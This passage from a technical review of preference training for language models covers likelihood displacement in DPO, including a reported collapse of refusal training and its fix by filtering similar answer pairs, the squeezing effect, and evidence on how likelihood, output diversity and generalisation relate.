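To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained models on each subset separately. Across all five subsets, the higher the scores, the more the likelihood of the preferred completions fell. In the lowest-scoring subsets, it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the fall. Two completions can therefore share few words and still be similar in the way the score measures.

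The score also depends on completion length. More than 99% of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's embeddings on this dataset were positive, so a longer dispreferred completion adds more positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues filter data with a length-normalised version because the filter would otherwise favour pairs with long preferred completions.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

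The same problem can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals and a second model chose between them, so training on these pairs resembled teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never".

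Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test prompts. In this catastrophic displacement, probability moved from refusals to answers that complied with unsafe requests.

Razin and colleagues prevented the fall by filtering out pairs of similar answers. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. The filter still worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but beyond that refusal rates dropped again, so most of the dataset was unusable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes pairs of similar answers as noisy, because the preference between two nearly equivalent answers is weak or ambiguous.

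Displacement is probably less harmful in ordinary instruction-following, where DPO often improves models without any such filter. One reason may be that, as *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* finds, a small set of outlier tokens accounts for much of the change in likelihood. If three tokens in a 200-token answer each lose 3 units of log-probability, the answer becomes about 8,000 times less likely, even if the model predicts the other 197 tokens as well as before.

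### The squeezing effect

Besides similarity between the preferred and rejected answers, another cause is what Ren and Sutherland (2025) call the squeezing effect. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, they tracked many kinds of response during DPO, including answers to other questions and rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers, and found that almost all of them became less likely. They traced this to training that pushes down tokens that are already improbable.

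In the simplest model, one step that lowers the log-probability of token y changes the logits as follows:

$$z_y\leftarrow z_y-s(1-p_y),\qquad z_k\leftarrow z_k+s\,p_k\quad\text{for every other token }k$$

where s is the size of the step and p is the current probability. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already has, so the likeliest token gains most. The table shows the effect of one step with s = 1 on four tokens.

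| | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Token B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Token C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Token D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.39 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than 0.01, but A's probability rises by 0.10. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which training did not target. Their logits rise by 0.20 and 0.09, but they lose probability because A's logit rises by 0.70 and only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Ren and Sutherland prove that the targeted token's probability always falls and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The remaining tokens can gain or lose probability, depending on the distribution. If all tokens start out equally likely, all the untargeted tokens gain equally.

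An upward push on a preferred token can offset this. If training also pushes up C after the same preceding text, the changes to A and B cancel, and C rises to 0.21. But two completions share their preceding text only until they first differ. After that, each downward push occurs in a context that isn't part of the preferred completion, so it affects the preferred completion only through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland leave this interaction to future work, so the softmax example alone doesn't show how much of the fall in the likelihood of preferred completions comes from squeezing.

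Their experiments show that this effect occurs in language models. They trained Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs and recorded the probability of the most likely next token at each position in the preferred completion. In one run of eight DPO epochs, the summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, while the preferred completions and the other responses became less likely. With more SFT before DPO, the probability of the other responses fell faster, as the theory predicts, because SFT leaves the model's distribution more peaked and the dispreferred completions less likely.

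Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, reproduced the effect in a small three-class classifier. They trained it to favour the first class, then pushed down the second, and the third fell as well. They also split the prediction error into directions and showed that downward pushes enlarge it fastest where the loss curves most steeply. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, a training method that counteracts this growth made the preferred completions more likely and stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability.

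Further evidence comes from a modified DPO, tested by Mouiche and Bahi, that weakens the downward push on a dispreferred completion once it is already unlikely. This was enough to turn the fall in the likelihood of preferred completions into a small rise. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) is one of the works that change the loss itself to counter this fall.

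### Lower likelihood without more variety

Squeezing sharpens the distribution, so a preferred completion can become less likely while the model's next token becomes more predictable. In the four-token example, if B is the preferred token, pushing down D lowers B's probability from 0.20 to 0.14 and the entropy from 1.20 to 0.90 bits. If A is the preferred token, pushing down A also makes the preferred token less likely, but it raises the entropy to 1.39 bits.

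*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers an intuition, not a proof, that the first pattern will dominate in DPO and that the overall distribution will become more peaked as squeezing affects more tokens. The rise from −113 to −63 supports this for the positions that Ren and Sutherland measured. However, they measured along fixed texts and did not test how much sampled answers differed. Squeezing alone therefore can't explain why lower likelihood tended to go with more distinct n-grams in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

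### Does it help to train on the model's own answers?

Off-policy training uses completions from people or other models, while on-policy training uses completions written by the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing should be weaker on-policy, because a model's own answers come from the more likely parts of its distribution. Lowering the probability of a dispreferred answer is then more like lowering that of A than that of D.

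They tested this idea indirectly by running SFT on both the preferred and the dispreferred completions before DPO, which made the dispreferred ones more likely. The likelihood of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO. After four epochs of DPO, this model beat one that had started from ordinary SFT in 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60% judged by Claude 3 Haiku. Mouiche and Bahi had less success with the same method on Pythia-410M. It reduced the fall in the log-likelihood of unrelated responses from 27.6 to 20.3, but that of the preferred completions fell by 12.2, slightly more than with standard DPO.

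Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) make a different case for fresh data in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If each response's probability could change independently, a DPO step would raise a response's probability only if it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the dataset than the current model implies. A response that wins 60% of the time would therefore become less likely if the model implied 75%, which corrects the model's overestimate. Regenerating the data as the model improves can also help training reach better answers that were missing from the original pairs.

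Training on one pair can also change the likelihood of responses in other pairs. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred completion became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. After one step on a whole dataset, many preferred completions became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses in different pairs. Razin and colleagues saw preferred completions become less likely even when training on a single prompt, so interference between pairs isn't required, but it may be an important cause of the fall in large datasets.

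On-policy data does not remove the problem. The refusal experiments used the models' own answers, but refusal rates still collapsed because the two answers in each pair were so similar. A related problem occurs in reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question, reinforces those that score above the group's average and penalises the rest. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that correct answers often gain very little probability under GRPO, or lose some.

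For models that use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes the same failure to wrong answers that the model assigns low probability and wrong answers whose embeddings resemble those of correct ones. Similar conditions lead to squeezing and high CHES scores in DPO. Sampling answers from the model makes very unlikely ones rarer, but it can make pairs of correct and wrong answers with similar embeddings more common, especially once training has made the model's answers more alike.

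## Why lower likelihood goes with more distinct n-grams

In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, the models that gave the preferred completions the lowest likelihood tended to use the most distinct n-grams. The squeezing effect suggests the opposite, that a model should become more repetitive as the preferred completions lose probability.

### The experiment

Shi and colleagues started from two instruction-tuned Cohere models, versions of Command R with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and used two preference datasets. One was a version of UltraFeedback with 62,600 training pairs and 647 evaluation pairs. The other, BinarizedPref, is private and has more than 100,000 examples, including conversations in several languages, synthetic code, tool use and requests for answers of a particular length.

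The experiments used DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, with six values each of β for DPO, τ for IPO, and the regularisation weight α for the hinge loss. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 32, just under 2,000 steps on UltraFeedback, and was monitored every 50 steps.

To measure completion likelihood, they averaged the log-probability per token over completions in the validation set. To measure variety, they had each model answer 433 private prompts on tasks such as coding, reasoning and answering questions about a given text, then computed EAD across the answers. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.75. Top-p sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least the chosen value.

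The likelihoods and the EAD scores therefore come from different texts, so any relationship between them must be due to how training changes the model.

### What the learning curves show

Among runs trained with the same loss, those with lower completion likelihood tended to have higher EAD, and the run with the lowest likelihood typically had the highest EAD throughout training. The pattern appeared for the 7B model on both datasets and for the 35B model on BinarizedPref. Shi and colleagues describe the correlation as strong, but their evidence consists of learning curves, and they give no coefficient in the main text or the appendices.

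Those curves contain fewer independent observations than they seem to. Successive checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model, so the comparison within each loss rests on six runs. Those runs also differ in β, which affects much more than likelihood. If a small β lowers likelihood and separately makes wording more varied, the two will be correlated even if neither influences the other.

Shi and colleagues also changed likelihood more directly by adding the NLL term to DPO. This term rewards a model for keeping the preferred completions likely. They tested three values of β and four weights λ, and EAD again varied with likelihood. Results with IPO were much the same, and in the 35B model, runs with similar likelihoods showed similar trends in diversity.

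This is better evidence that likelihood matters, but it has two weaknesses. First, the NLL term trains the model to imitate the preferred completions, and imitating one dataset's style could make answers to different prompts more alike regardless of how the likelihood changed. Second, where changing λ barely changed the likelihood, the runs had probably produced almost identical models, which would also have similar diversity.

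### The proposed mechanism

Shi and colleagues attribute the pattern to changes in next-token probabilities. At the start of training, the tokens of the preferred completion tend to be more likely than the alternatives. As these preferred tokens become less likely, the model chooses other plausible tokens more often, so its wording becomes more varied.

One test prompt asks for a description of a family home for sale. Four of the five competitor models began with "Welcome to", and the fifth began with "Nestled in the heart of". If the preferred answers in a dataset also tended to begin with "Welcome", a model that learned to give that word less probability would more often begin with "Nestled" or another word.

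The entropy of the ten most likely next tokens supports this account early in training. In the DPO and IPO runs, it rose at first as the likelihood of the preferred completions fell, so the model was spreading its probability more evenly over the leading candidates. Later the entropy began to fall, while EAD kept rising. Shi and colleagues take the fall in entropy to mean that the preferred completion's tokens had dropped below other candidates, and that the model had begun to favour less relevant tokens. Since the model was by then becoming more certain about each token, a wider spread of probability can explain at most the early part of the rise in EAD.

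This explanation also assumes that the lost probability goes to several alternatives rather than mainly to one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a theorem on how DPO shifts probability and concludes that outputs that began with a high probability may become more likely even though raters did not prefer them. *SPS* (2026) also describes the squeezing effect in reinforcement learning. The later fall in entropy in the DPO and IPO runs fits these results better than the early rise does.

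### Likelihood does not measure spread

A short calculation shows why completion likelihood can't settle the matter. Let p be the distribution that the preferred completions come from and π the model. The average negative log-likelihood of the completions is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log\pi(y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)+\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$$

The same identity holds for whole completions and for the next token after a given text. H(p), the entropy of the data, is the same for every model, so if the likelihood of the preferred completions falls, KL(p‖π) must have risen. The model has then moved away from the data. The model's entropy, H(π), does not appear in the formula.

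Suppose a model can choose among four tokens, and the preferred completion always contains token A. The table shows the model at three points in training. Its last column gives the probability that two independent samples match.

| | A | B | C | D | Negative log-likelihood of A (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Two samples match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 73% |
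| Middle | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.32 | 1.92 | 28% |
| End | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.85 | 73% |

The probability of A falls throughout training. Entropy more than doubles by the middle of training and then returns to its starting value, because B is by then as probable as A was at the start. Lower likelihood of A therefore goes with more variety in the first half of training and less in the second. The top-10 entropy in the DPO and IPO runs rose and fell in the same way.

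Likelihood does limit the spread, and more tightly when it is high. With A at 0.85, the entropy of the four tokens must lie between 0.61 and 0.85 bits, depending on how the other three share the remainder. With A at 0.05, it can be anywhere from 0.29 to 1.79 bits, so a low likelihood is almost no guide to variety. A model that gives the preferred token a very high probability has little room for alternatives, so it must lose some likelihood before it can become much more varied at that point in the text.

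### Different answers to different prompts

EAD across prompts can also rise without any increase in the spread at a single prompt. Let X be the prompt and Y the model's output. The total entropy of the outputs splits into two parts:

$$H(Y)=H(Y\mid X)+I(X;Y)$$

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) measures how much the output varies when the prompt stays the same, and the mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much the output depends on the prompt. An increase in either can raise the number of distinct n-grams across prompts.

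For example, a model might be asked for a property listing, a recipe and a letter. Before training, it opens each answer with "Here" 85% of the time and with "Nestled", "Preheat" and "Dear" 5% of the time each. After training, it opens the listing with "Nestled", the recipe with "Preheat" and the letter with "Dear" 85% of the time, and uses each of the other three words 5% of the time. The entropy of the first word is still 0.85 bits for any one request, but its entropy across all three requests combined has risen from 0.85 to 1.79 bits. If the preferred completions in the dataset all begin with "Here", their likelihood has fallen. The model repeats itself less from one request to the next, but someone who repeats the same request will see no more variety than before.

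*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) deliberately uses the same decomposition. The condition is a set of weights on competing objectives, and the aim is a model whose outputs differ between sets of weights but stay consistent under each.

This gives a second possible explanation for the late phase of the DPO and IPO runs. Entropy fell and EAD rose, as they would if the model became more certain about each answer while its answers to different prompts grew less alike. Shi and colleagues prefer the explanation that the new tokens are irrelevant, and the decline in win probability at about the same time supports theirs. Sampling several answers to each prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

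### Distance from the starting model

Likelihood and EAD may be related only because both change as a model moves away from its starting point. Training time alone does not explain the pattern, since runs with lower likelihood had higher EAD at the same stage of training. But runs with a smaller β can move further in the same number of steps, and a model that has moved further may have learned many things that affect its wording, such as using fewer stock phrases or giving more detail.

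Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show why distance should lower likelihood. Averaged over text from the reference model, the change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is zero when training begins and negative as soon as the models differ, however the trained model has changed. In the four-token example, with the starting distribution as the reference, the divergence grows from 0 to 0.62 and then to 3.27 bits, while entropy rises and then falls.

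The argument applies to preferred completions only if the reference model writes text like them, which is roughly the case after SFT on those same completions. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises it as a proof that DPO inevitably lowers their likelihood, and that goes too far. For completions from any other distribution p, the average change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$$

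This is positive when training brings the model closer to p. Rafailov and colleagues saw the difference when they trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. DPO lowered the likelihood of both preferred and dispreferred summaries when it followed SFT, but without SFT the preferred summaries stayed more likely than under the reference model.

Shi and colleagues do not describe any SFT on the preferred completions before preference training, so distance from the reference model did not have to lower the likelihood of those completions. That distance is still a serious rival explanation, because the settings that produced the lowest likelihoods probably also let the models move furthest. Shi and colleagues do not report the KL divergence from the starting model. Comparing runs with equal divergence but different likelihoods would show whether likelihood predicts EAD independently of distance.

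### Stray tokens and truncated sampling

Part of the rise in EAD may come from bad text, since nonsense can add distinct n-grams, and the effect is larger for longer n-grams. Suppose two answers contain the same 20-token sentence. Each copy has 16 runs of five tokens, so 16 of the 32 runs are distinct and distinct-5 is 0.50. If one token in the middle of the second copy changes to an unrelated word, five of its runs become new. This single mistake raises distinct-5 to 21/32, or 0.66.

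Random noise from very unlikely tokens is not a good explanation for the higher EAD, because the sampling settings filter those tokens out. A temperature of 0.5 squares every token's probability before rescaling, and top-p then removes the least likely tokens. Suppose ten tokens have a probability of 0.05 each, while 1,000 others share the remaining half equally. After squaring and rescaling, the top ten hold 99% of the probability, and top-p removes the rest. An irrelevant word can therefore appear often only if training has made it one of the most likely tokens.

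Truncation also weakens the relationship between likelihood and variety. A large fall in likelihood can leave the sampled text unchanged, while a small one can make it visibly more varied if it brings more tokens within the top-p cutoff. At the start of the four-token example, squaring raises A's share from 85% to 99%, so top-p keeps only A. If the other three tokens share the remainder equally, the model samples A every time until A's probability drops below one half. In the middle of training, with A at 0.40, it samples A two-thirds of the time and two of the other tokens one-sixth of the time each. At the end of training, it always samples B.

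Shi and colleagues generated the answers for EAD at only one sampling setting, so the relationship they found could look different at others. At a temperature of 1 without top-p, gradual changes in probability would produce gradual changes in the text, and words from the tail of the distribution would also appear.

A higher n-gram score also doesn't guarantee more useful alternatives. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) compared random sampling from tokens above a probability threshold with a method that systematically explores the likely continuations. For thresholds below 0.3, random sampling produced much more varied 10-grams within each answer. But its answers were no better under majority voting, and the systematic method generally outperformed it.

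### Answer length

EAD corrects imperfectly for length, so differences in answer length could explain why models that assign a lower likelihood to preferred completions have a higher EAD. Shi and colleagues tested for this by correlating the likelihood of preferred completions with the average length of the models' answers. The coefficient was −0.114 for the 7B model (p = 0.266) and 0.198 for the 35B model (p = 0.173). Neither correlation is statistically significant, and they have opposite signs. In a linear fit, likelihood would account for about 1% of the variation in length for the smaller model and 4% for the larger one.

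Length is therefore not an obvious cause, but the test doesn't rule it out, because it pools all three losses, while the relationship between likelihood and EAD holds within each loss. Lower likelihood could go with longer answers under DPO and shorter ones under the hinge loss, and these effects would cancel when pooled. Correlating length with EAD separately for each loss would be a better test.

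### The DPO stage in Olmo 3

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment. An exact replication would be difficult for outsiders because the 7B model, the 433 prompts and the second dataset are all private. The closest later evidence is from Karouzos and colleagues, who measured the diversity of Olmo 3's outputs immediately before and after DPO. The table shows their scores for the Think and Instruct lines, averaged over 15 tasks.

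| Measure | Line | Before DPO | After DPO | Change by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | Instruct | 0.56 | 0.61 | rose on 12 of 15 |
| EAD | Think | 0.55 | 0.60 | rose on 13 of 15 |
| Embedding distance | Instruct | 0.19 | 0.12 | fell on 14 of 15 |
| Embedding distance | Think | 0.12 | 0.10 | fell on 12 of 15 |

DPO made the answers more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. The contrast is sharpest for the Instruct line's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. Across sixteen summaries of each article, EAD, a measure of distinct n-grams, rose from 0.43 to 0.53, while the embedding distance fell from 0.223 to 0.075.

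In the Think line, SFT raised average EAD from 0.42 to 0.55 before DPO, a larger rise than the one during DPO, so more varied wording is not unique to training on preference pairs. In the reinforcement learning stage after DPO, EAD fell on all 15 tasks for Instruct and on most tasks for Think. The scores do not show that falling likelihood caused the rise during DPO, because Karouzos and colleagues did not measure the likelihood of preferred completions. Their comparison also uses several answers to the same prompt, unlike that of Shi and colleagues.

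### Reconciling the result with diversity collapse

Preference training can reduce output diversity even if lower likelihood goes with more distinct n-grams among the trained models. Shi and colleagues mainly compared trained models with one another, not with the models they came from. Suppose a model has a diversity score of 0.80 after SFT, and two DPO runs starting from it end at 0.60 and 0.70. Both runs have reduced diversity, but the second model is more diverse than the first.

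That explanation is incomplete, because EAD also rose during the DPO and IPO runs. Command R was already instruction-tuned, which may have removed much of the base model's variety before the experiment began. The rise in EAD would not necessarily have restored that variety.

Measured diversity also depends on whether the answers being compared respond to the same prompt or to different ones. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiments, RLHF made answers to the same prompt much more alike but had little or no effect on variety across prompts. An n-gram count over 433 different prompts measures variety across prompts.

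The difference between wording and meaning is probably the most important. The Olmo 3 comparison used the same prompts before and after training, as the studies of collapse did, yet EAD rose during DPO while semantic diversity fell. Changing only the measure reversed the result. Shi and colleagues did not measure semantic diversity, so their models with the most distinct n-grams may have produced more varied content or only more varied wording.

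## Whether more varied output helps generalisation

Shi and colleagues argue that the extra variety that comes with a slightly lower completion likelihood helps a model generalise to unseen situations. Their evidence is that early in training, the models' n-gram diversity across prompts and their win probability against other chatbots rose together. In some runs, win probability later fell while n-gram diversity kept rising, so the claim applies only to moderate variety.

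### What the win probability measured

Generalisation usually means performing well on inputs unlike the training data. Shi and colleagues measured it on the same 433 private prompts they used for their n-gram counts. A private reward model compared the answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Llama 3 chat models. At the time, this reward model ranked first on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models identify the better of two answers.

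The prompts were new to the models, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how much they differed from the training data. Some were probably quite close to it, because the test set and BinarizedPref, one of the two training sets, both include code generation and requests for answers of a given length.

The study also didn't compare performance on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Other researchers do this by reporting a generalisation gap, which is a model's score on inputs like its training data minus its score on inputs from elsewhere. Without that comparison, a rising win probability shows that the models gave better answers to new prompts, as they should after any successful training, but not that they became better at handling unfamiliar ones.

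### Two curves rising together

Output variety and win probability could rise together without either causing the other, because preference training is meant to raise win probability and also changes a model's wording.

Shi and colleagues manipulated likelihood by adding the NLL term with different weights. When this barely changed the likelihood of the preferred completions, it also barely changed win probability. But they never changed the variety of the output while holding likelihood fixed, so their evidence about variety is only observational.

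There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that variety raises win probability directly. For one prompt, win probability is an average over the model's possible answers, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so a model scores highest by giving its best answer every time. Suppose three possible answers have win probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. A model that gives the worst answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time scores 0.45. Giving all three equally often is more varied and raises the score to 0.57, but only because the model gives the worst answer less often. Always giving the best answer would raise the score to 0.70.

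Variety can help indirectly when a model learns from its own samples, because trying a wider range of answers makes it more likely to find good ones. This doesn't apply to the experiments by Shi and colleagues, who trained on fixed sets of preference pairs.

Better generalisation could also cause more varied output. A model that learns to fit its answers to each request will win more often and use more distinct n-grams across prompts.

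### RLHF on unfamiliar inputs

Kirk and colleagues tested generalisation more directly, using inputs from outside the training distribution. They had models trained to summarise Reddit posts summarise news articles from CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written reference. RLHF beat SFT on both kinds of text, and best-of-16 sampling beat RLHF. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts, so RLHF's advantage was in summarisation generally, not in coping with the change of domain.

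The reward model lost little accuracy in the change from Reddit posts to news articles. It agreed with human choices on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs, even though people agreed with one another less often about the news summaries. Kirk and colleagues infer that best-of-16 did worse on news only because the SFT model that wrote its candidate summaries also did worse.

The instruction-following models were tested on two unfamiliar sets of prompts. AlpacaEval collects prompts from several public datasets, and Sequential Instructions contains multi-step requests whose steps often build on one another. RLHF had the highest win rate on both. On AlpacaEval, all three methods had similar generalisation gaps, although RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher than on familiar prompts. On Sequential Instructions, the harder test, RLHF generalised much better than SFT.

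Kirk and colleagues conclude that current methods trade diversity for generalisation. However, their evidence for lower diversity and better generalisation comes from different tasks. RLHF clearly reduced diversity in summarisation, where its generalisation gap was about the same as SFT's. It generalised clearly better in instruction following, where they found no meaningful differences in diversity. Best-of-16 also complicates their conclusion, because its summaries were the best on news and varied at least as much across Reddit posts as SFT's did.

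In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) extended the instruction-following tests to more training methods, including DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Kirk and colleagues had used. DPO and PPO both made answers less semantically diverse than SFT did. The researchers then used a language model to judge how often each model's answers were at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. The table shows the percentage-point change in this rate from familiar prompts to the two unfamiliar test sets, at a sampling temperature of 1.

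| Method | AlpacaEval | Sequential Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | −10.3 | +8.5 |
| PPO | −18.8 | −2.2 |

DPO generalised better than SFT and PPO generalised worse, although both reduced diversity. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear advantage for PPO on Sequential Instructions. The results may differ because their judge assessed overall quality, or because Janiak and colleagues included safety data in the preference training. The generalisation gaps also depend on the quality of each test set's reference answers, which may explain why some scores rose on unfamiliar prompts.

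Both studies changed the training method and only observed how varied the outputs were. They show that models with less varied outputs can do better on unfamiliar inputs, but not that the loss of variety caused the improvement.

### Comparing methods and comparing runs

More varied output went with better answers in Shi and colleagues' early checkpoints, but with worse answers in Kirk and colleagues' comparison of RLHF and SFT. Both patterns can hold in the same set of models. Suppose two SFT models have diversity scores of 0.80 and 0.85 and win rates of 30% and 34%, while two RLHF models have diversity scores of 0.50 and 0.60 and win rates of 55% and 60%. Within each method, the more varied model wins more often, even though the RLHF models are less varied than the SFT models and win more often.

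The patterns can differ because one comparison is between training methods and the other is between runs of the same method. SFT and RLHF learn from different signals, and learning from a reward model can both improve answers and make them less varied. Runs of one method differ mainly in how far the model moves from its starting point, and a model that moves further early on may learn more about what judges like and also change its wording more. The studies also measure diversity differently. Kirk and colleagues found the largest losses in per-input diversity, while Shi and colleagues counted n-grams across inputs.

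Even within one method, diversity and quality can change in the same direction or in opposite directions. When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty in RLHF, both fell. When Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) raised it from 0.05 to 0.075 for Gemma-2B in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, diversity increased and quality fell. A correlation across settings is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if diversity alone changed.

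### From Reddit posts to news articles

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) later studied the same change of domain with more training methods. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on CNN/DailyMail articles. Besides SFT, DPO and GRPO, they used KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference loss and needs no reference model.

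They also trained models on news articles for which no human preferences were available. The teacher model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote a new summary of each article. They used this summary as the preferred completion and the original human-written summary as the dispreferred one, a procedure called pseudo-labelling.

The table compares models trained on Reddit data alone with models trained on the teacher's news summaries. Win rates are against human-written news summaries, as judged by GPT-5 nano. The embedding distances come from 16 summaries of each article.

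| Method | Reddit training: win rate on news | Reddit training: embedding distance | Teacher's summaries: win rate on news | Teacher's summaries: embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.1% | 0.46 | 83.4% | 0.07 |
| DPO | 58.1% | 0.24 | 78.5% | 0.07 |
| KTO | 51.1% | 0.41 | 83.0% | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 35.3% | 0.32 | 82.4% | 0.08 |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 0.35 | 80.2% | 0.25 |

Training on the teacher's summaries raised every win rate and lowered every diversity score. Karouzos and colleagues call this a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, but they varied the training method and the data, and only measured the resulting diversity. A more obvious cause of the gains is that these models had trained on news articles and on summaries written by a much larger model.

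A further experiment separated those two advantages. When the teacher summarised Reddit posts instead, DPO's win rate on news rose only from 58.1% to 62.9%, compared with 78.5% after training on news. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the same kind of text as the test.

News was no longer an unfamiliar domain for the models trained on the teacher's news summaries, but Reddit was, and they did very well on it. The DPO model trained on those summaries won 95.8% of comparisons on Reddit posts, while the DPO model trained on Reddit data won 89.9%. The news-trained model's summaries of any one news article were nearly identical in meaning, yet what it had learned carried over to Reddit. The study doesn't report how varied its Reddit summaries were.

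A high win rate doesn't require such a large loss of variety. With the teacher's data, GRPO had a slightly higher win rate on news than DPO and more than three times the embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that GRPO preserves variety because the model trains on its own samples and a KL penalty keeps it near the reference model.

The results from training on Reddit also show why the size of the generalisation gap can mislead. DPO's win rate fell from 89.9% on Reddit to 58.1% on news, a gap of 31.8 points, while GRPO's fell from 62.6% to 58.8%, a gap of 3.8 points. The two models did about equally well on news, and GRPO's gap was smaller because its win rate on Reddit was much lower.

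The judge also saw only one summary at a time, so the win rate couldn't reflect repetition that someone reading many summaries would notice. After training on the teacher's summaries, the DPO model opened its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football with "The article discusses". About 10% of summaries from models trained on this data followed a fixed template of such phrases, close to the teacher's 10.5%. The figure was about 0.2% for models trained on Reddit data and for the human-written summaries.

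### Variety inside the model

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, studied a different kind of variety. They fed 15,000 web texts into each model and recorded its internal representation of the last token, which is a long list of numbers. They then measured how many directions these representations varied in, using a score called RankMe:

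$$\mathrm{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along direction i. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the score is 10. The formula resembles the Vendi score, but it applies to how a model represents different texts and not to how much its answers differ.

In Tülu 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, RankMe rose during SFT and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Li and colleagues associate the rise with better performance on familiar data and worse performance on unfamiliar data. If RankMe were a good proxy for output variety, this association would contradict Shi and colleagues' claim.

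The test on unfamiliar data used SFT, not DPO. Li and colleagues took versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same set of conversations. Versions with more pretraining had higher RankMe scores and predicted held-out conversations from that dataset better, but they predicted answers from another dataset worse. The experiment varied the amount of pretraining, which could affect both RankMe and robustness. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

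RankMe also seems to be a poor proxy for output variety. It rose during DPO in Tülu 3.1, whereas DPO in Olmo 3 made answers to the same prompt more alike in meaning. These are different models, but both results could occur in one model, because it can represent 1,000 prompts in very different ways and still give each only one answer.

### Raising variety on purpose

Sun and colleagues come closer to manipulating variety itself. Their method, curiosity-driven RLHF, gives the model an extra reward during reinforcement learning for choices that lead somewhere unfamiliar. A small network tries to predict the language model's next internal state from its current state and the token it has just chosen. The reward for each token is

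$$r_t=r_t^{\text{(e)}}+\eta\,r_t^{\text{(i)}}$$

Here $r_t^{\text{(e)}}$ is the usual RLHF reward, including the KL penalty, $r_t^{\text{(i)}}$ is a bonus based on the network's prediction error, and η sets its weight. The bonus is zero if the model chose its most likely token. As a situation recurs, the network's predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so the model has to keep trying new things to receive it.

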